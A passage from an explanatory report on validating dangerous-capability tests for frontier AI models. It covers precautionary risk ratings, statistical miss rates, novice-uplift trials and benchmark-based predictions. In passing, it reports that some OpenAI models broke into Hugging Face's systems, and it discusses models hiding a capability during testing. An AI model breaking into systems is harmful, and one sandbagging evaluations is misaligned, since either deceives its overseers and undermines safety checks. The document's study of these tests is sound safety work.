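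Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. By applying the stronger protections as a precaution, it could release the model before it had finished determining the model's status, and it could still return to the weaker protections later. The classifiers' narrow scope made this more practical, because Anthropic expected them to block legitimate requests in only a small part of its traffic.

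Anthropic ruled out the need for AI Safety Level 4, the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define that level, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching Level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, under which the levels describe safeguards. On that reading, Anthropic could judge that a model lacked a more dangerous capability without having specified the safeguards for it. But outsiders would struggle to check such a judgement, and a miss at the higher level could do more harm.

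### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to that level. The company reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together bring a model over the threshold. This approach guards against missing a gradual rise in capability because each new model looks comparable to the last.

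The test results alone would have supported either decision. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI compared scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. On a test of correcting laboratory protocols, none reached the median expert's 42%. A rule that required expert-level scores on every test before calling a model dangerous would have cleared the agent.

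*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

For hacking, by contrast, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be very capable but below High. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February 2026 because the model had passed all three of its "canary thresholds", which are cut-offs on tests of finding and exploiting flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, though it wasn't certain the model had it.

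This puts the burden of proof on safety only after a model has passed every test. Earlier models had failed at least one, and OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that they were not High. If each of the three tests independently missed 10% of dangerous models, a rule that requires all three to flag a model would miss 27%.

OpenAI defends the requirement with a review of past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, all of which required all three skills. That is a good reason unless an experienced attacker supplies a skill the model lacks. The tests are also narrower than the skills they are meant to measure. The consistency test, CVE-Bench, covers only web applications, so a model could fail it and still be very good at attacking operating systems.

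GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. Even if every run were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. If OpenAI distinguished the two models by this test, chance could easily explain why it cleared one and not the other.

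GPT-5.3-Codex may equally have been a false alarm. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment by a security company, describes the High classification as conservative. The model was strong on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. OpenAI kept the precaution anyway. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model to get the High-level protections against hacking.

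### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on Astra in 25 days. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence".

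The further testing worked like a second stage. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

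Before that conclusion, OpenAI restricted network access, added monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. If it had waited, Astra would have gone without these extra controls for most of August.

OpenAI may not have treated Astra exactly as it would have treated a model it knew to be Critical. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its strengthened controls. It also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter rules. The new controls may have been good enough to make a complete halt unnecessary. But OpenAI was still strengthening them when it made the decision, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules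 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the framework.

### When the rule lowers misses

The rule works only if the developer decides in advance what "ruled out" means. Suppose the developer in the worked example plans to clear only models that score below −0.33, but a review board sometimes finds reasons to clear models that score up to one standard deviation above that threshold. If the board cleared every such model, the miss rate would rise from 1% to 9%. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, because most models with those scores are harmless.

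A company is most tempted to say it can rule out danger when the response would be expensive. Anthropic's classifiers affected a narrow range of requests, so admitting uncertainty about Opus 4 cost it relatively little. Halting development would cost far more, and the company that would bear that cost also decides whether it can rule out danger. OpenAI did admit that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which counts against the most cynical prediction, that companies would never admit this when the response is expensive. However, it did not halt all development.

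Developers can fairly object to fixing the standard in advance, because tests go out of date. When OpenAI replaced its hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. A 70% cut-off carried over from the old set would have been much harder to reach, so dangerous models would have been more likely to score below it and pass. OpenAI ran two older models on the new challenges for comparison. A developer can use such results to convert the old cut-off (if scores fell by 40%, 70% would become about 42%) and can commit to that method before testing the new model.

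## How a cut-off can be validated when dangerous models are few

A tester can measure a miss rate only on models already known to be dangerous, and very few exist. Developers gave most of the high ratings described so far as a precaution, because they could not rule the capability out. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability is the main exception. If a test flags one confirmed dangerous model, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 95%.

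Astra is also hard to use for validating a hacking test, because OpenAI classified it partly on the basis of hacking tests. If a test's own scores help decide which models count as dangerous, the test will seem to miss very few of them. Validation therefore requires a separate measure of what models can do, and enough models to compare that measure with the test.

### How many dangerous models it takes

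Engineers have a similar problem when they must show that a product rarely fails but have never seen it fail. In zero-failure testing, they run a set number of trials and accept the product only if all of them succeed. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Missing an under-age customer is a legal matter, while flagging an adult only means an assistant has to check their age.

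The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts on one model, but each trial now uses up a whole dangerous model instead of a prompt. To show with confidence *c* that the miss rate is below *m*, the tester needs

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *m*)

dangerous models and no misses. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 models. For a miss rate below 1%, the number is 299.

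| Dangerous models, all flagged | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the midpoint cut-off gets this result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 45% | 42% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 299 | 1% | practically zero |

The last column uses the midpoint cut-off from the worked example, which misses 15.9% of dangerous models. A validation on ten dangerous models would show no misses 18% of the time.

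Even a good cut-off, with a true miss rate of 1%, will miss at least one of 59 models and fail the test 45% of the time. The tester could allow one miss in 93 models, or two in 124, and keep the same standard of proof. The good cut-off would then pass 76% or 87% of the time, respectively, instead of 55%. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures because age checks are easy to repeat. For dangerous models, the reason to allow none is that the test then needs the fewest models.

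Counting flags ignores how far above the cut-off a model scores. A tester who assumes that dangerous models' scores follow a bell curve can use the scores instead. Suppose the sample's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the worked example, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the cut-off misses no more than 1% of dangerous models.

| Dangerous models in the sample | Cut-off needed | False alarms |
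|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | −1.98 | 98% |
| 30 | −1.06 | 86% |
| 100 | −0.68 | 75% |
| Curve known exactly | −0.33 | 63% |

With ten models, the mean and the spread are so uncertain that the tester would have to flag nearly everything. The result also depends on the bell curve fitting the lower tail, where ten models provide the least evidence about the distribution's shape.

### Versions of the same model

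These numbers are valid only if each dangerous model is an independent trial. Models from the same family share much of their training and many tendencies, such as refusing certain questions, so a test that detects one will probably detect the others.

The correction for reworded prompts also applies to models from the same family. Suppose ten dangerous models come from two families of five, and the test's results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The ten models then count as about 3.3 independent models, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 26% to 59%. If models in a family always gave the same result, the ten would count as two and the bound would be 78%.

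There may be too few model families in the world to show that a cut-off has a low miss rate. If each of the 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 had one independent dangerous model, and the test flagged all 12 models, the miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

Small samples of models have misled researchers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models' scores on two safety benchmarks and at first found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models could shift the 18-model correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. A tester can check a cut-off the same way, by removing one developer's models at a time and seeing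 whether the result holds.

### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores

A tester with ten dangerous models can set the cut-off just below their lowest score and report that the test missed none. Even a useless test would get this result. The next dangerous model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest. The expected miss rate is therefore about 9%.

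Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their cut-off this way, and they acknowledge that doing so can make software look more reliable than a cut-off fixed beforehand would.

The 26% upper bound holds only if the tester chose the test and the rule "use the lowest of the ten scores" in advance. Suppose the tester instead tries five equally good tests with independent errors, sets each cut-off at the lowest score of any dangerous model, and keeps the test with the fewest false alarms. The chance that the true miss rate is above 26% then rises from 5% to 23%, and the expected miss rate rises from 9% to 20%.

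Less obvious choices cause the same problem. A tester might drop a low-scoring dangerous model as an outlier. They might also keep improving the prompts for a known dangerous model until it reaches the cut-off, then give new models only the standard prompts. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that developers could instead state their cut-off before the test, but point out that everyone would then need to know what happens if the test fails.

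### What could serve as the truth?

For biological weapons, the closest thing to a direct measurement is a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

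Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but in the main analysis the difference was not statistically significant on any task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

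Whether this means the models are harmless depends on the capability threshold. If a model counts as dangerous once it makes novices five times as likely to succeed, the trial is fairly good evidence that these models fell short of that threshold with users like these. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* If the threshold is a doubling, the trial can't show whether the models reached it, because the interval includes both no effect and more than a doubling.

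So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If it were used to test for models with that effect, its miss rate would be 64%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with that power, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

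A bigger trial of the same kind would still leave the miss rate unknown. Participants could switch between three companies' models, so the trial doesn't show which individual models were dangerous. It also found no dangerous models, so it can't be used to estimate how many a cut-off would miss. If all the models were harmless, the result would be evidence about false alarms instead. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so in that case a cut-off at expert level on that test would have flagged a harmless model.

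Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might use the models better. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested.

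### Why the null result may not last

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where they had gone wrong. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a problem a computer can solve, and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 succeeded. This suggests that nearly four in five of them failed at the assembly.

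Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and the notebooks showed that some of them used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the handwork could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21%, although some who chose wrongly might have failed at the handwork anyway.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the view that the need for practical skill alone protects against novices, and it limits how long a verdict of "harmless" stays valid. Using the 2025 result to label a 2026 model harmless assumes that the newer model gives the same bad advice. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices would succeed with the newer models, because the participants didn't use them.

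Expert judgement would be a quicker source of ground truth, but it has been wrong about this trial too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them to complete the core tasks. The same kinds of forecaster had earlier expected models to match virologists on a written test years later than they did. Because forecasters underestimated the models' test scores but overestimated their effect in the laboratory, a tester can't correct for expert error by always adjusting in the same direction.

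### Later trials

Trials on computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. It suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Testers might therefore call the same model dangerous or harmless depending on whether they took the digital or the laboratory tasks as the ground truth.

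*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) fixed more of these choices in advance. The study, mostly by Amazon researchers, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It defined a non-expert, which for biology meant someone with at least one college course in a relevant subject but no completed degree in it. It also limited the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and required a statistically significant improvement over public tools. Some participants planned an attack with a model from the start, some planned without one, and some made a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had made them.

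On one measure, the models gave expert-level instruction in all four areas, so a cut-off at that level would have flagged all four. The study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. That result is the closest these trials came to a confirmed positive, though it concerns plans on paper. The non-significant results in the other three areas don't prove those flags false, for the same reason as in the laboratory trial.

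In a small trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. This comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the help people can already get, but not whether Beam is dangerous, since both models might be. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

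### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Human trials are also slow. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. According to the post, money is less of an obstacle than staff, because a leading biology benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million, and adding another model to an existing trial is straightforward.

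*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes to run fewer trials and fill the gaps with predictions. Researchers would collect the models that have been through a human trial and fit a regression, a formula that relates the measured uplift to benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + β*ₙBₙ*

*U* is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. A developer could predict the uplift of a new version from its benchmark scores alone. The developer would run human trials as spot checks and whenever the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance. Each danger could have its own formula, with biology exams predicting biological uplift and programming tests predicting uplift in hacking.

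This is a sensible way to ration trials, but there is very little data to fit the formula. Only five of the nine public evaluations listed in the paper report a ratio, and they give nine ratios in total, seven of them for Anthropic's models. The ratios are also noisy. A trial in the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, while a later trial of the same model on the same kind of task gave 1.5. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Opus 4 (2.5). With so few ratios and several benchmarks to choose from, researchers could easily find a formula that fits past results but doesn't predict new ones, as happened with the correlation across seven models.

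The ratio is unstable when few people succeed without help. In the laboratory trial it was 0.79 for the core tasks, but it would have been 1.97 if two people in the internet group had succeeded instead of five. If nobody in that group had succeeded, it would have been infinite. The paper proposes to treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it might just be due to chance.

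A developer also has to allow for the formula's error when deciding what prediction should trigger a trial. Suppose a model counts as dangerous at an uplift of 3, and predictions have a standard error of 0.5. If the trigger is also 3, a model right at the threshold will go without a trial half the time. To reduce this to 5%, the developer needs to lower the trigger to about 2.2.

The standard error may be much larger than that. For harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, the paper gives an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25 as an example of strong predictive performance. *R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so an *R*² of 0.25 would leave three quarters unexplained. The typical error would be 87% as large as if researchers ignored the stand-in task and always guessed the average.

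*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares this problem with surrogate endpoints in medicine, such as using a blood test in place of survival. A surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the patients the claim is about. Here, models at or beyond the capability threshold correspond to those patients. If all the trials so far involved models below the threshold, the formula must extrapolate into the range where misses happen.

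METR's post suggests a similar division of labour, with trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. It limits the idea to releases in which the developer does not publish the model's weights. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the developer can tighten the safeguards on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

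### Stand-ins for dangerous models

A developer that can't find enough dangerous models could make harmless substitutes. It could invent an operating system with its own security flaws and train some models, but not others, to attack it. The developer would then know which models had the skill. It could make as many models as it liked, and train some to hide the skill or to have only just enough of it. Howe's experiment on small models similarly compared models that could learn a harmless ability with models that could not.

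Running the usual test on these models would show how often testers fail to bring out a skill the model has, but not whether the cut-off is in the right place, because it wouldn't reveal what score a model gets when it becomes able to help with a real attack. A skill that a developer has just trained into a model may also be easier to bring out than one that emerged from general training. And if all the substitutes start from the same base model, testing 59 of them amounts to far fewer than 59 independent trials.

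A cheaper option is to retest older models with better methods. Better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws from 5% to 100%, so a tester with a 50% cut-off would have cleared the model at first and flagged it on the retest. By retesting many older models, a developer could estimate how often weak elicitation put a model on the wrong side of the cut-off in its original tests. But a model that scores above the cut-off on a retest isn't necessarily dangerous, so the original result was a miss only if the cut-off is right. The estimate may also be too low for new models, which tend to gain more from large token budgets than older ones did.

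Sometimes a trial, an incident or a more exact test later shows whether a model is dangerous, and the developer can then check whether the original test flagged it. This is the only substitute that uses real dangerous capabilities, but it is biased if developers study the models they flagged more closely than the ones they cleared. Suppose a test flags 16 of 20 dangerous models. The developer closely studies all the flagged models but only a quarter of the cleared ones, and discovers the 16 flagged dangerous models and one of the four missed ones. The miss rate then appears to be 1 in 17, or 6%, when it is really 20%.

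The developer can correct this by studying a random sample of the cleared models and counting each miss it finds four times. The correction is rough with so few models, because the sample has about a 32% chance of containing none of the four missed models. Waiting for incidents is worse, since a dangerous model may cause no harm for years if nobody tries to misuse it.

### A validation procedure

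The difficulties above suggest an order in which to do things.

1. Define the capability before designing the test. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that testers can measure, that clearly relates to the threat, and that experts can agree a model has or hasn't passed. They argue that disagreements at the design stage do much less harm than disputes once the results are in. The definition should say who the user is, what help they already have, and how large an improvement counts.
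2. Fix the cut-off, the tolerable miss rate and the elicitation budget, and give them to an outside party before testing. The plan should also state what will happen if a known dangerous model passes. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and their analysis plan before anyone knew which participants had used a model.
3. Test on model families that played no part in choosing the cut-off. With ten families, a tester might use five to set the cut-off and five to check it. A clean result on five would give an upper bound of 45%. The tester could also set the cut-off on nine families, check it on the tenth, and repeat this for each family. That uses the data better, but the ten results are no longer independent, so the simple formula doesn't apply.
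4. Report the upper bound on the miss rate next to the number of misses. "No misses in eight independent families, so the miss rate is below 31%" is much more informative than "no misses". Results from trained substitutes should have their own line, because they measure only some of the ways a test can miss.
5. Repeat the check when new model families appear or elicitation improves.

If the tolerable miss rate is 1% and the bound is 31%, the cut-off has not been validated. The developer may still have good reasons to think the true rate is lower. For example, every dangerous model in the sample may have scored high. The developer should present those reasons separately, because they depend on assumptions about the scores, and those assumptions can't be confirmed with only eight families.

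### How age checks and drug trials compare

Makers of age-check software can follow these steps much more easily, because teenagers are plentiful and have documented ages. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues simulated age estimates with random errors and set the cut-off high enough to flag everyone under 18.

| People under 18 in the test | Cut-off (estimated age) | Adults flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 23.4 | 18% |
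| 600 | 26.9 | 29% |
| 1,500 | 25.1 | 23% |

The test with 600 people has the strictest cut-off because of one person whose estimated age was far too high. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues would keep such a case if the software was at fault, but want test sets good enough to rule out other causes, such as a poor photograph. The same distinction matters when a dangerous model gets a very low score. If a tool broke during the test, the tester should fix it and run the test again, but if the model was hiding its ability, dropping the score would remove the kind of miss that testers most need to find.

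Drug regulators had a harder time, because serious side effects can be rare and nobody knows in advance which patients will have them. Regulators at first treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recounts, and disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for large trials with plans registered in advance. AI testers can now register their plans too, but they can't match the size of these trials, because a developer can't obtain another thousand dangerous models the way a drug company can recruit another thousand patients.

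In the age checks, a test that allows no misses never gets easier to pass when Ivrissimtzis and colleagues add an under-age person to a test set. This feature would transfer well to tests for dangerous models. A regulator could keep a permanent collection of confirmed dangerous models, add each new one, and require every new version of a test to flag them all at the published cut-off. Developers would have to preserve the old models and keep them available for testing. The regulator would also need to keep some of the collection secret. Otherwise, test designers could adjust their questions until the test flagged the known models, without making it any better at catching new ones.
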